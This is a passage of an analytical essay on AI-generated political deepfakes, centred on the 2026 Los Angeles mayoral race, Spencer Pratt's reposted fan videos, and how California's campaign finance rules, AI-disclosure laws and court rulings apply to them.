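Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from northern Kentucky and a prominent critic of Trump, lost his primary to Ed Gallrein in May 2026. During the campaign, the MAGA Kentucky Political Action Committee paid for an ad that accused Massie of being in a "throuple", a three-person romantic relationship, with the Democratic representatives Ilhan Omar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. AI-made pictures showed him dining with them, holding hands and checking into a hotel. Gerbo quotes the narration, which called this "worse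 than adultery" and a "complete and total betrayal" of Trump and Kentucky conservatives. The ad disclosed its use of AI in a small disclaimer. Massie replied that its makers were "hoping the older generation won't realize it's an AI-generated lie".

The ad is a deepfake on both definitions. Its pictures look literal. Members of Congress do eat in restaurants and stay in hotels, and a viewer who had the sound off and missed the small print would see what appears to be real footage of a married politician's affair. The ad's makers could point to the narration in their defense, since on a generous reading it makes the affair a figure of speech for voting with the other party, no more literal than Bass's throne. The disclaimer reduces the risk of deception only for viewers who notice it.

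It is less clear how many people the ad fooled. Schneid reports that Massie told NBC's "Meet the Press" that it was "actually very effective on the Boomers", but he had just lost by 10 points and had an obvious reason to think so. Gallrein did especially well among older voters, but he also had millions of dollars behind him in what Gerbo calls the most expensive House race ever for advertising. Seth McLaughlin, a political reporter whom Gerbo interviewed, thought any direct link between the ad and the result was "quite debatable". Researchers at the University of Florida told McLaughlin that smooth, polished images are easier for an aging brain to process and so easier to mistake for real ones. That is a reason to expect some older viewers to believe such an ad, but it doesn't show how many believed this one.

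Massie's side also used AI. One ad showed Gallrein abandoning Trump in a foxhole, which also never happened, but probably no one would believe it did.

### The Biden robocall

The best-known political deepfake of the previous presidential election was audio only. In January 2024, before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters there received automated phone calls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote (Fortune, 2024). State officials said the calls broke New Hampshire's laws against voter suppression. In February, the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls. The company that sent the messages agreed to pay a $1 million fine.

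*AI has invaded the L.A. mayor's race* mistakenly blames Republicans for the fake Biden calls. Steve Kramer, a Democratic consultant, commissioned them. He had worked for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden in the primary, and he said afterward that he had wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. Even if that was his motive, the calls were deceptive, because the demonstration worked only if the people who answered believed they were hearing Biden.

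The robocall is a deepfake under either definition. The voice was recognizable, nothing in the call marked it as a joke, and recorded messages from politicians about elections are normal.

Murphy's phrase is alarming largely because it brings to mind cases like the robocall, which was alarming because it was deceptive. Under the likeness definition, he is right about the Batman and Star Wars videos, but the charge would apply equally to the video of Cuomo washing windows, which need not alarm anyone. Under the deception definition, his charge is wrong for the Batman and Star Wars videos and doubtful for the mock Bass ad. Murphy could reply that putting invented words in a real politician's mouth is wrong even if it fools nobody. That position is reasonable, and many people hold something like it, but it needs a separate argument.

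### The same words without the costumes

Suppose Curran had kept his scripts and the imitated voices but shown the politicians in their usual clothes and rooms. Bass would be easier to recognize, but nothing else important would change under the likeness definition. Under the deception definition, whether a video counted as a deepfake would depend on the line being spoken.

If Newsom gave his instruction to "finish the job" of burning Los Angeles from a lectern, most people would probably still find it absurd, since no governor would announce such a thing. They might believe it in a muffled recording of a private phone call. Raman's line from the Batman video, "let's move the drug addicts closer", is closer to something a politician might let slip. If a realistic Raman said it from her seat at City Hall, many viewers would believe it, and her critics understood her vote on encampments in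 much that way. The puppet strings therefore matter more for showing that her line is invented than the Emperor's robe does for Newsom's.

In 2025, a Republican Senate campaign in Georgia made something very like the version without costumes. Representative Mike Collins released a video in which an AI-generated Jon Ossoff, the Democratic incumbent, admits that his vote to shut down the government will hurt farmers, then adds, "But I wouldn't know." *AI Fuels a new Wave of Political Lies* (Hurt and Skeet, 2025) opens with this ad. The fake speech is probably no more insulting than Newsom's joke in the Batman video, but viewers can't tell from Ossoff's appearance that he didn't say it.

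The same contrast appears outside politics. Public quotes a Wall Street Journal report on AI fakes about a case in which one JPMorgan executive accused another of sexual harassment. In one clip, one of the executives, a woman, dances in an office while male co-workers shower her with dollar bills. The example the Journal considered "particularly alarming" shows the two executives smiling over a glass of wine in a cafe. That scene is milder but plausible, and if it had happened, people would have taken it as evidence against the accusation.

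Costumes can also lead viewers to disbelieve something true. Someone who sensibly discounts everything in the Batman video will discount Harris's endorsement of Bass, which was real.

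## What "fan-made" means when a candidate reposts

Pratt called the AI videos "fan-made" in an Instagram video that he later deleted, according to NBC News Clone. The phrase literally describes only who made the videos, but it also suggests who paid for them, who decided what went into them, and who is responsible for spreading them. These may be different people, since a fan can work from a campaign's script or take money from a third party.

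Strictly, a fan-made video is one made by a supporter whom the campaign did not commission, pay or direct. A candidate's repost doesn't change whether the video is fan-made, because it happens after the video is made. For the same reason, saying that the video was fan-made doesn't answer an objection to the repost.

### Who made, directed and paid for the videos

No one disputes that Curran and Sonoiki made the best-known videos. Haskell reported that Pratt's campaign "isn't making the ads", which is slightly too strong. Washington Monthly wrote that "most" of the AI videos came from outside the campaign, and the mock attack ad on Pratt was probably an exception.

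It is harder to establish who directed the videos. The campaign denied commissioning the Batman video, but a campaign can influence a video without commissioning it, for example by suggesting a joke or telling the maker which attack it plans next. When the Southern California News Group asked whether the campaign had coordinated any of the videos with outside creators, the campaign didn't directly answer, the Miami Herald reported. It referred to a CNN interview in which Pratt had said that outside supporters made many of the videos and that he was "excited that anybody is sharing anything that they feel like is positive."

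Not much follows from the campaign's failure to answer, since it also ignored other reporters' questions, including some about matters it had no obvious reason to hide. A more suggestive line in *AI has invaded the L.A. mayor's race* describes Pratt as "pulling in a number of content creators" to make AI videos for his campaign. That could mean he recruited them, but the same article calls the videos "fan-generated", so it more likely means he attracted them.

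The Batman video offers some support for the campaign's denial. Its known political details, such as Harris's endorsement and Raman's vote on encampments, were public before Curran posted it, so he could have written it all from the news. That doesn't rule out contact with the campaign, but nothing reported about the video would have required it.

Murphy wondered who was paying for the videos, but possibly nobody was. At Seedance's prices, the footage for the Batman video would have cost a few hundred dollars at most, and Curran may have donated his time. He also earned money from X, $27,000 in two weeks according to Pirate Wires, so he had a reason to make popular short films whether or not a campaign wanted them. That figure predates the Batman video, and his earnings from the Pratt videos are not public.

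The campaign may well have paid the clippers who made short excerpts from footage of Pratt. Michigan Public called them freelance, which suggests payment, but gave no rates, totals or names. If the campaign hired them, their clips were not strictly fan-made, even if some of the clippers were fans.

### Who spread them

People with large audiences helped Pratt spread the videos. Elon Musk, who has 240 million followers, repeatedly shared and replied to Pratt's posts, according to Michigan Public. The conservative commentators Laura Loomer, Ben Shapiro and Benny Johnson commented on Pratt's material and reposted it. Mike Bonin, a former city councilman who directs a public affairs institute at Cal State Los Angeles, said that candidates on the right enter an internet ecosystem "well-practiced in promoting itself", an advantage he thought left-leaning candidates lacked.

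Follower counts overstate this help, since most followers never see a given post. The Batman video's views on X equaled about 2 percent of Musk's follower count. The platforms' software may also have helped. Karen North, the USC professor, told Schneid that people suspect TikTok and similar platforms of favoring AI-made content.

Rick Klein of ABC News saw the videos as a new kind of grassroots support and told Haskell that making one's own video is a way of "buying into a campaign". This seems right about the people who made them, but it poorly describes how the videos got their audience, because one enthusiast's film can reach millions through a few famous accounts.

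Pratt said he reposts a great deal of supporters' material without necessarily reviewing every clip in detail. That is believable for a minor clip but hard to believe for the Batman video, which is short and was the most talked-about video of the campaign. Pratt also went on to share more of Curran's work. Meghan Daum, the columnist who had endorsed him, worried that undecided voters would mostly "think they're coming directly from the campaign." Although those voters would be wrong about who made the videos, Pratt did want people to see them.

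### When outside help becomes a contribution

The Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC) writes and enforces California's campaign finance rules, and the Los Angeles City Ethics Commission enforces both state and city law.

*California Regulations § 18215 Contribution* defines a contribution as a payment for political purposes for which the donor doesn't get full value in return. The money doesn't have to go to the candidate. If a supporter pays for an ad that expressly urges people to vote for a candidate, and coordinates it with the candidate, the candidate has generally received a nonmonetary contribution and must report it, according to the FPPC's *Campaign Manual 1* (2023). One donor could give a candidate for mayor at most $1,800, the amount that Jeanie Buss of the Los Angeles Lakers gave Pratt, according to Particle.news' *Spencer Pratt's Viral Ad Recasts L.A. Mayor Race*. If the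 supporter doesn't coordinate the same ad with the candidate, the payment is an independent expenditure, which the candidate doesn't have to report and which can be far more than $1,800.

A great deal therefore depends on what coordination is. The FPPC's *Made at the Behest; Independent versus Coordinated Expenditures* defines it broadly. A spender coordinates by acting at the candidate's request or suggestion, or by consulting the candidate, before making the communication. Discussing its content, timing or intended audience is enough. The agency also presumes coordination in some situations unless someone shows otherwise, for instance if the spender:

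- relied on information from the campaign about its needs, plans or messaging;
- republished all or a substantial part of the campaign's own video footage;
- hired a consultant who was also advising the candidate on strategy.

Answering a candidate's general appeal for support is not coordination, and neither is telling the candidate about an ad after paying for it.

Reposting a video cannot make it a coordinated one, because the video is already finished and public, as the Batman film was when Pratt shared it on May 5. The repost might have worked as a request for the next film, since Curran could now be fairly sure that Pratt would welcome another. But a repost is public and contains no instructions, which makes it more like a general appeal for support than a private conversation about content.

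Reposting may matter more under the rules on naming an ad's sponsor. *California Regulations § 18450.2 Definitions. Authorized and Paid for* can treat a cheap electronic communication as a committee's own if the committee disseminates it, with an exception involving social media advertisements.

A campaign can't always avoid a penalty by saying it knew nothing. Lenhard (2015), a campaign finance lawyer, describes a case in which former staff members of the Coto campaign ran a mail and field operation through a group called Vote Matters. The FPPC found no evidence that the campaign had authorized the work or known of it, but concluded that it "should have been aware" of spending on that scale and penalized it for accepting an excessive contribution. The former staff members' involvement and the scale of the spending both seem to have mattered, whereas Curran is not known to have worked for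 the Pratt campaign and his films were cheap.

### The exemption for unpaid internet activity

The rule most directly relevant to the videos is the FPPC's Regulation 18215.2, *Uncompensated Internet Activity by Individuals that is not a Contribution or Expenditure*, which the agency adopted in 2010. When individuals use the internet to support or oppose a candidate, their unpaid work and their use of equipment and services for it do not count as contributions or expenditures. The exemption applies whether they are "acting independently or in coordination with any candidate".

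Those last words make the news group's question about coordination less important than it looks. If Pratt had phoned Curran in early May and described the throne, the cake and the tomatoes, and Curran had then made the film unpaid with his own tools, it would apparently still be neither a contribution nor an expenditure. It would not be fan-made in the strict sense, though, because the candidate would have directed it. Wendy Carrillo, a former state legislator who wrote one of California's AI labeling laws, spoke of supporters creating videos and "then gifting them to a campaign". That is a fair description in ordinary English, but campaign finance law usually assigns no value to such a gift.

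The exemption doesn't cover payments for public advertisements, or more than nominal fees for placing a message on someone else's website. A blogger who gets most of his advertising revenue from a single candidate or committee can't claim it either. The regulation lists software and subscription fees among the equipment and services, so a Seedance subscription is probably exempt, but someone could argue that Curran's fees were payments for an advertisement. The distinction would hardly matter for one film, since a few hundred dollars is well below the $1,800 limit.

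The exemption is for individuals, and Curran owns a production company. If Menace Studio paid employees to work on the videos, their work was not uncompensated. The state exemption also may not be the only rule that applies to a race for mayor, because the Los Angeles City Ethics Commission's *2022 Contributor Guide* (2022) lists the city charter's campaign finance provisions among the laws that govern city elections.

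In 2010 an unpaid supporter with a laptop could write a blog post, but a film with a burning city, a palace and a crowd of extras needed a budget, which triggered the contribution rules. AI has removed most of that cost. The exemption depends on whether anyone was paid, not on how polished the work is or how many people watch it.

### The union ad

The unions' backhanded ad against Pratt cost far more than the footage in any of Curran's films, and its sponsors had to report it. The Los Angeles County Federation of Labor, which supported Bass, sponsored a committee called "LA Unions Opposed to Spencer Pratt for Mayor 2026". *Union-funded anti-Spencer Pratt ad sparks backlash* (Wehner, 2026) reports that the committee filed a Form 496 with the city's Ethics Commission disclosing $221,000 in spending on digital advertising. The ad named its sponsors and carried a disclaimer that no city candidate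 had authorized or coordinated it, according to Particle.news' *Labor-Backed Ad Targeting Spencer Pratt Goes Viral on the Right*.

The 30-second ad calls Pratt "the last thing Los Angeles needs for mayor". It complains that he wants thousands more police officers and less power for public employee unions, then tells viewers to vote no. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas wrote that the ad "could well elect Pratt."

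Fernando Guerra, a political scientist at Loyola Marymount University, told Goldberg in *Union-funded 'attack ad' against LA mayoral candidate Spencer Pratt* that the federation was trying to choose Bass's opponent for November. There was a precedent in 2024, when Adam Schiff, a Democrat running for the US Senate, released an ad that treated the Republican Steve Garvey as his main rival. Analysts saw the ad as a way to keep two other Democrats out of the runoff. The federation called Pratt's ideas "half-baked" and did not respond when asked whether it was trying to help him with Republicans.

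Raman called the ad "cynical". At a debate on May 5, she had already asked Bass why she was promoting a "MAGA Republican" and whether she preferred him as a competitor. "I don't want any competitors, how about that?" Bass replied. Bass's campaign dismissed as a conspiracy theory the idea that it was coordinating with Pratt. The law barred Bass and the federation from discussing campaign messages with each other.

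Anyone who looked up the union ad could learn who had paid for it and how much. But if Guerra is right, the ad would have misled them about its purpose, because the committee's name and the final line both presented it as an attack on Pratt. The Batman video's aim is obvious, but it is unknown whether anyone besides Curran paid for it. Murphy's complaint about hidden payers doesn't apply to the union ad, though that ad may have been the more misleading of the two.

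### Four possible makers

The rules are easier to compare if the film stays the same and only the maker's situation changes.

If a stranger made the Batman video at home for $100, posted it and never spoke to the campaign, the exemption would cover the work and probably the software, so there would be nothing to report. Pratt's repost wouldn't change that. Musk's wouldn't either, because the regulation counts forwarding messages and social networking as internet activities.

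If the stranger pays X $5,000 to promote the post, the exemption no longer covers him. Whether the payment is an independent expenditure then depends on whether the film expressly advocates a vote. According to the FPPC's *Committee Qualification*, that always depends on the film's words and message. The union ad clearly advocates a vote. None of the reported dialogue in the Batman video tells anyone how to vote, so the stranger could argue that it doesn't. If he lost that argument, he would have to file a copy of the ad with the city, because his spending exceeds the $1,000 threshold in the Los Angeles City Ethics Commission's *Independent Spenders*. And if he had raised $2,000 or more from friends for the promotion, he would have to register as a committee.

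The maker probably keeps the exemption if X pays him according to how many people watch, at least when X pays everyone on the same terms. This seems close to Curran's situation. One could object that his work isn't "uncompensated", since he earned $27,000 in two weeks from his films. The regulation doesn't address platform payouts directly, but it excludes bloggers who get most of their advertising revenue from one candidate or committee. That clause would have little point if advertising revenue from any source already disqualified them, and X is neither a candidate nor a committee. A special payment from X for pro-Pratt films would be a different case, but nobody has produced evidence of one.

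In the third case, the campaign sends the maker footage of Pratt at his burned lot. If the finished film reproduces a substantial part of it, the FPPC presumes coordination. It is less clear whether the presumption applies if the maker uses the footage only as a reference for an AI model, because the model produces new pictures and the original may not appear. A photograph or press release from the campaign is not enough by itself to show coordination. If the campaign also discussed the film's content with the maker, that discussion is itself coordination, and no presumption is needed.

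Even then, an unpaid maker using his own tools keeps the exemption. The footage matters once somebody spends money. If the maker pays X $5,000 to promote a coordinated film that urges a vote for Pratt, that payment is a contribution well over the limit, and the campaign has to report it.

Finally, suppose the campaign likes the Batman video and hires its maker a week later. The video is still fan-made, since coordination has to come before the communication. But if the campaign had promised him the job in return for the video, the work was compensated, even though the contract came later.

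Once the campaign hired him, his films became campaign work, and where he posts them affects how the campaign reports his pay. Under the FPPC's *Reporting an Expenditure for Paid Online Communications*, a committee that pays someone to post favorable content on accounts other than its own must list the amount, the person's name and username, and the address of each post, under the code "WEB". The campaign does not have to list these details if he produces content only for its own accounts, but the payment is still a campaign expense.

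The same rules would apply to the clippers if the campaign paid them, whether directly or through a third party such as a marketing firm. *California Regulations § 18431 Reporting of Expenditures* also covers spending by vendors and subvendors on a campaign's behalf. Posts are exempt if they are not advertisements and conspicuously state that the campaign paid for them.

### Complaints and enforcement

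TheWrap, Michigan Public and the Miami Herald mention no complaint about who paid for the videos or whether the campaign coordinated them. All three reports appeared before the primary, so they couldn't have covered a later complaint. A complaint could also exist without the public knowing, because the Los Angeles City Ethics Commission keeps its investigations confidential and will not confirm or deny receiving one. A case first becomes public when the commission issues a formal accusation, well into the process, and some cases end before that with a warning or no action.

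The commission can open an investigation based on a news article, without a complaint. It has four years from an alleged violation to bring a case, and longer if someone concealed the facts, so the deadline for anything connected with the Batman video would be May 2030 at the earliest. The maximum fine is $5,000 per violation or three times the money at issue, whichever is greater, so for a film that cost a few hundred dollars it would be $5,000 per violation.

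## What California's labeling laws required

Murphy also complained that the videos had no disclaimer, which nobody seems to have disputed. Two California laws could have required one in May 2026. AB 2355, passed in 2024, makes political committees label some AI-generated advertisements. An older law on materially deceptive media covers everyone, but only for fakes of a candidate that could pass as real. The Legislature had also passed two broader laws in 2024, AB 2839 and AB 2655, but a federal court had already struck them down.

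### AB 2355

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2355* (2024) puts the labeling duty on any committee that "creates, originally publishes, or originally distributes" a qualified political advertisement. This covers candidates' own campaign committees and outside committees like the labor federation's.

The definition of "advertisement" reproduced in Legalfina's *Section § 84501* is narrow. It covers only public communications that a committee has authorized and paid for to support or oppose a candidate or ballot measure. An advertisement is "qualified" if AI generated or substantially altered any of its pictures or sound, but the act limits what counts as generated or substantially altered. Media made entirely with AI counts only if it "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be authentic". Real media that AI has altered counts only if the change would give a reasonable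 person a fundamentally different understanding of it, and cropping and color edits don't count.

An all-AI advertisement that nobody could mistake for real footage therefore needs no label. Lawmakers intended this. Two lawyers at the FPPC, the state's campaign finance agency, wrote in a memo to its commissioners that one Assembly committee worried a broader bill would cover photographs taken with AI-assisted autofocus, and another wanted the act limited to deceptive uses (Bainbridge and Norton (2026), in *Adoption of Proposed 18450.12 and Amendments to Regulation 18401*).

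The label must read "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence." If a 99-second video paid for by an outside committee needed the label, it would have to appear at the start for at least ten seconds, in white letters on a black band across the bottom of the screen. Candidates have more freedom on social media. The California Fair Political Practices Commission's *Political Advertising Disclosures* (2025), a chart for candidates' committees, allows them to put the "paid for by" notice either on each post or on their profile's header picture, and calls for the AI label "in the same manner". Apparently a candidate could put the label only on a profile page, which most viewers of the video never open.

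The FPPC enforces the act and can ask a court to order compliance or impose a fine of up to $5,000 per violation, but a violation is not a misdemeanor. The agency has asked the Legislature for $710,000 to buy software that detects AI-generated content in campaign advertisements, according to GovTech.

### What "authentic" meant in May

The FPPC hadn't settled how to apply the authenticity test when the Batman video came out. Its lawyers had proposed a regulation in April, after complaints about unlabeled campaign advertisements, but the draft interpreted only the rule for altered media. They thought the rule for media made entirely with AI was already "a clear, bright-line rule" (Bainbridge and Norton (2026), in *Prenotice Discussion, Proposed 18450.12 and Amendments to Regulation 18401*).

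The commissioners discussed the draft on May 14, the day after Pratt posted his fake attack ad. The California Fair Political Practices Commission's *Minutes of Hearing, Public Session* (2026) record that they found the subject complex and that the chair, Adam Silver, wanted more advice from campaigns before they went further. By August, the lawyers had changed their minds about the bright line, and Bainbridge and Norton wrote that both tests were "susceptible to varying interpretations".

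The California Fair Political Practices Commission adopted a final version of its AI disclosure rule on August 20, eleven weeks after the primary. Under *§ 18450.12. Artificial Intelligence Disclosure* (2026), AI media meets the test if it shows an identifiable person saying or doing something they didn't say or do, or if it realistically depicts something that never happened. Obvious cartoons don't need a label, which would probably exempt the animation of Pratt rolling Bass away in a dumpster.

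If a committee had paid for the Batman video, it is unclear whether the regulation would have required a label. Read literally, it would have, because the video shows an identifiable Newsom eating cake in a palace, which never happened. But Silver said at the August meeting that the test is whether the whole advertisement, in context, would mislead a reasonable person about its authenticity. Under that test, the palace scene would not require a label, because nobody would think it was real. Silver's reading seems better, because the act covers media made entirely with AI only when it looks authentic, and a regulation can't require more than the act it interprets.

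### The law on deceptive media

The older law began as the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 730* (2019). AB 972 extended it in 2022 until January 1, 2027, so it was in force during the primary. Its text appears in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 686* (2026), which Newsom signed on September 19 and which extends it again, to January 1, 2031. A person, committee or other entity breaks this law only if all of the following are true:

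1. It distributes the media within 60 days of an election in which the candidate shown is on the ballot.
2. The media is materially deceptive. That means someone has intentionally manipulated an image or recording of the candidate so that it would look authentic to a reasonable person, and would leave that person with a fundamentally different impression from the original.
3. The distributor acts with actual malice. The law doesn't define the term, but in libel cases it means knowing that something is false or recklessly ignoring whether it is.
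4. The distributor means to damage the candidate's reputation, or to trick voters into supporting or opposing the candidate.

A label removes the liability. On a video, the label must read "This video has been manipulated" for the whole running time, in text at least as large as any other on the screen. The law exempts satire and parody even without a label, but it defines neither term.

The candidate shown can sue for damages or for an order to stop the distribution, and courts must hear such cases ahead of others. But the candidate has to prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil suits. The court can also make the losing side pay the winner's legal fees. The high standard and the risk of paying those fees could discourage a mayor from suing over a video that shows the mayor in a Joker costume.

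The test under AB 2355 is how a reasonable person would understand the advertisement, regardless of the committee's intentions. The older law requires proof of what the distributor knew and intended.

The older law's wording may also not cover video generated entirely by AI. It refers to a recording that someone has "manipulated" and compares it with the "unaltered, original version". That fits a real speech slowed down to make the speaker sound drunk, but a clip from Seedance may have no original. A court could decide that inventing a scene is an extreme way of manipulating someone's image, or that the Legislature didn't cover it in 2019. AB 2355 avoids the problem by setting a separate test for media generated entirely by AI.

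### Curran posts the Batman video

AB 2355 almost certainly didn't apply when Curran posted the film on May 5, because he isn't known to have been a committee or to have worked for one. But he has not publicly disclosed who financed the film, according to CBS News. If a committee paid for it, the film was an advertisement, and the committee would have had to label it if it looked authentic.

The older law applies to individuals, and the post came 28 days before the primary. Malice and intent would be fairly easy to show, since Curran knew that he had invented the scenes and was trying to damage Bass's reputation. But Newsom and Harris weren't on the ballot, so the law doesn't cover their likenesses, although Newsom's is the most convincing in the film. The remaining targets are Bass, in the Joker's makeup, and Raman, on puppet strings, and no reasonable person would take either for authentic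 footage. Even if a court disagreed, the satire exemption would very probably protect Curran.

### Pratt reposts it

Pratt's repost falls outside AB 2355 because his committee did not create the film or "originally" publish or distribute it, and because the committee did not pay for the repost. Bainbridge and Norton also read the act as applying only to paid political advertisements.

If the committee had paid X to promote the repost, one of those reasons would no longer have applied, because the committee would have spent money on the communication. It would still not have been the original distributor, unless the FPPC treated the paid promotion as a new advertisement. "Originally" more naturally means the first time anywhere than the first time on a particular platform, though one could argue that a new copy uploaded to Instagram is originally published there.

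The older law doesn't include the word "originally" and covers anyone who distributes the media, so a repost probably counts. Like Curran, Pratt avoids liability because the film doesn't look authentic and is satire. If it had been a convincing fake of Bass taking a bribe, Pratt could have been liable for sharing it, even though a fan had made it.

### Pratt posts his own AI ad

AB 2355 comes closest to applying to the fake attack ad that Pratt posted on May 13, because his campaign seems to have made it. The Daily Wire credits Pratt with creating it. Whether it was legally an advertisement depends on whether his committee paid for it. If the only cost was paid staff time, then according to the FPPC's chart, a social media post needs no disclosure unless the account was created only for advertising. A subscription to a video model would be another cost, but Pratt or a supporter may have already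 paid for it personally.

The ad also has to look authentic to require a label. Its invented residents resemble the ordinary voters in many campaign commercials, but what they say is too absurd for them to pass as real people. The jogging mother explains that fleeing drug addicts is the only exercise she gets, then asks whether Pratt wants her "to be fat". The father in front of the fire orders his crying daughter to smile. In August, Zachary Norton, one of the two FPPC lawyers, told the commissioners that an unidentified AI voice does not by itself require a label, though it might if the ad presented it as the voice of a real person, such as a local business owner.

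The last image is harder to judge. The Daily Wire describes it as a photo of Bass "in an intimate embrace" with Fidel Castro, the late Cuban leader. If AI made or altered that picture, it is the only part of the ad that imitates a real politician, and a reasonable person might take it for an old photograph. The context still suggests a joke, and the regulation that mentions identifiable people didn't exist yet, but a careful lawyer would have advised adding a label.

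Pratt added a notice in a reply under the post. If AB 2355 required a label, the reply was probably not enough, because the advertisement itself must "include" the label and the only alternative in the chart is the profile header. This is the only post that may have broken the law, but it more likely did not, because a violation would require both a payment by the committee and a picture that passed as real.

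The older law fits less well because the only image of a candidate is again the Castro picture, which appears in an obvious parody. The ad was also falsely presented as the work of Bass's campaign, but this law covers false recordings of a candidate, not false claims about who made an ad.

### The mock Bass advertisement

Curran's imitation Bass commercial differs from the Batman video mainly in how ordinary the mayor looks. AB 2355 covers neither, because an individual made each video and Pratt passed it on. If Pratt's committee had commissioned the commercial, the FPPC's later examples would make a label a close question. In slides for the August meeting (Norton, in *Regulation 18450.12. Artificial Intelligence Disclosure*), a fictional Candidate Smith says in an AI-generated voice that he voted to raise taxes five times. He never said it, so the ad needs a label. Bass reciting her accomplishments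 on an invented walk is similar. Another slide says that an AI picture of the State Capitol on fire would need a label if the ad presented the fire as real. In Curran's video, though, viewers can tell from the fire that they are watching a joke.

Bass was a candidate in an election less than 60 days away, and the video was plainly meant to hurt her reputation. Under the older law, a court would still have to decide whether the video looked authentic and whether it was satire. Matt Lesenyie, the political scientist who had likened it to satire, told the Southern California News Group that "the law's not there yet" when asked whether disclosure laws should apply to it, the Miami Herald reported.

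The exemption probably protects the full video. It might not protect somebody who posted only the encampment scene and presented it as a real Bass commercial, since that would be hard to call parody. The case against that person would still have a weakness, because there may be no original recording to compare the scene with.

After the May meeting, FPPC staff asked the ethics commissions of Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Diego to comment on the draft regulation. Staff at those commissions generally said they had not yet run into specific problems with AI disclosure.

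### The third-party gap

Wendy Carrillo, the former legislator who wrote AB 2355, told the news group that if a candidate could share a third party's AI content without a label, that was a loophole, and she wanted it closed. Carrillo supported Bass, but her objection would apply equally to a Bass fan's video of Pratt. She was not asking for a ban. "It just requires a disclaimer," she said.

Chris Micheli, a veteran Sacramento lobbyist, said it is harder to regulate an individual's speech than a candidate's or campaign's. Laws on political speech get strict scrutiny under the First Amendment, which protects a person's right to advocate. Micheli hadn't followed the race closely and was speaking generally.

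His point is a much stronger argument against making Curran label his films than against making Pratt label what he shares. A rule requiring candidates to label what they repost would exempt hobbyists and apply to people who already deal with lawyers and disclosure forms. It could be hard to follow, though, because a candidate may not know how a supporter made a clip.

Closing the gap might still not have put a label on the Batman video, because AB 2355 would have to cover reposts and also drop or loosen its authenticity test. Carrillo's April 2024 draft of the bill covered any "person, committee, or other entity" and let any registered voter go to court over an unlabeled ad. But it applied only to paid advertisements and exempted satire, so it would not have covered Curran's free post either.

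The 2026 bills didn't clearly close the gap either. AB 686 changed only the older law's expiry date. AB 502 would prohibit certain deceptive election communications and exempt satire only if it carried a specified disclosure. That would be a much bigger change for someone like Curran. GovBuddy's *AB 502* still described the bill as a proposal on September 20.

AB 1130 concerns people whom campaigns pay to post. California already required them to disclose the payment, but Silver told Campaigns & Elections' *Q&A* (2026) that the FPPC could penalize only committees that failed to tell them about the rule. The bill would let the FPPC fine both the posters and the committees directly. It passed the Senate on August 24, and Newsom has until the end of September to sign or veto it, according to Associated Press' *California lawmakers vote to increase transparency over influencers’ paid political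 posts* (2026). The bill could affect paid clippers like those Pratt's campaign may have used, but not an unpaid filmmaker.

Lesenyie suspected that legislators might be reluctant to go further because they may want AI tools for their own campaigns.

### Other states, Washington and the platforms

Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California* counted 28 states with laws on deepfakes in political communications in September 2025, and Jackson put the number at 30 in July 2026. In more than half of the 28 states, the laws applied only during a set period before an election, as California's older law does, and most exempted labeled material. According to *AI has invaded the L.A. mayor's race*, Texas and Minnesota prohibit political deepfakes for a set number of days before an election, while the other states on its list require disclosure.

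Oregon's law covers depictions of events that did not occur, if a reasonable person would believe they show a real individual, so it would probably exclude the Batman video, as California's laws do. Michigan's law has been used only once, by a state Senate candidate who sued over how they were portrayed. Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs a technology policy center at New York University, told Jackson that lawmakers should regulate deception whether the tool is AI, Photoshop or an actor. California's older law is closer to that idea than AB 2355 is, because the older law's definition doesn't mention AI.

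No general federal rule covers AI in political advertising. The Federal Election Commission had declined to write one and by August had lacked a quorum for more than a year. Senator Adam Schiff of California reintroduced the AI Ads Act on July 30. Semafor's *Senate Democrat’s new bills would restrict AI-powered ads and paid influencers* names the Pratt race as one of two California contests behind his proposals. According to WSJ Free Expression's *Democrats vs. the AI Ad Machine*, the bill would prohibit using AI to represent candidates or committees falsely and to solicit campaign funds. It would amend federal election law, so it wouldn't apply to a mayoral race.

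The platforms had adopted their own rules in the years before the race. In 2024, YouTube began requiring creators to disclose realistic AI-made scenes, but not clearly unrealistic ones. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, introduced a similar requirement that year for photorealistic video and realistic audio, and TikTok had already told users to label realistic AI content. X, where the Pratt videos drew most of their attention, instead had a policy aimed at deceptive media likely to cause harm. The Batman video is hard to classify under a realism test because it shows a realistic Newsom face in an unrealistic scene.

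Since August 2026, after the primary, California's SB 942 has required large AI companies to embed software-detectable marks in their output, according to the California State Assembly. A platform could use these marks to label a video even if the person posting it didn't disclose that it was AI-generated.

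## Satire, free speech and the courts

A law that made Curran label his films would have to cover unpaid posts by individuals, and courts would probably reject it. In 2024, California enacted AB 2839, which let people sue anyone who shared a deceptive fake of a candidate, and AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove such fakes. A federal judge ruled against both laws in a case that began with a parody of Kamala Harris.

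### The Harris parody

Christopher Kohls posts political comedy online as "Mr Reagan". On July 26, 2024, soon after Harris replaced Joe Biden in the presidential race, Kohls released a fake campaign ad in which an AI imitation of her voice makes the case for electing her. The fake Harris says Biden "finally exposed his senility at the debate" and calls herself "the ultimate diversity hire".

Kohls put the word "parody" in the video's title. Elon Musk shared the video on X the same day without saying it was a parody, and it drew more than 100 million views, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026). Alliance Defending Freedom is a conservative legal group that represents several of the challengers.

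Two days later, Newsom posted a screenshot of a news story about Musk's post, wrote that the video "should be illegal" and promised to sign a bill within weeks. He signed both laws on September 17. Kohls's lawyers say in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) that they sued minutes later. X, the video platform Rumble and the satirical website The Babylon Bee also sued, as did Kelly Chang Rickert, a California attorney who had wanted to repost the Harris video. All the cases went to John Mendez, a federal judge in Sacramento.

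### What the two laws required

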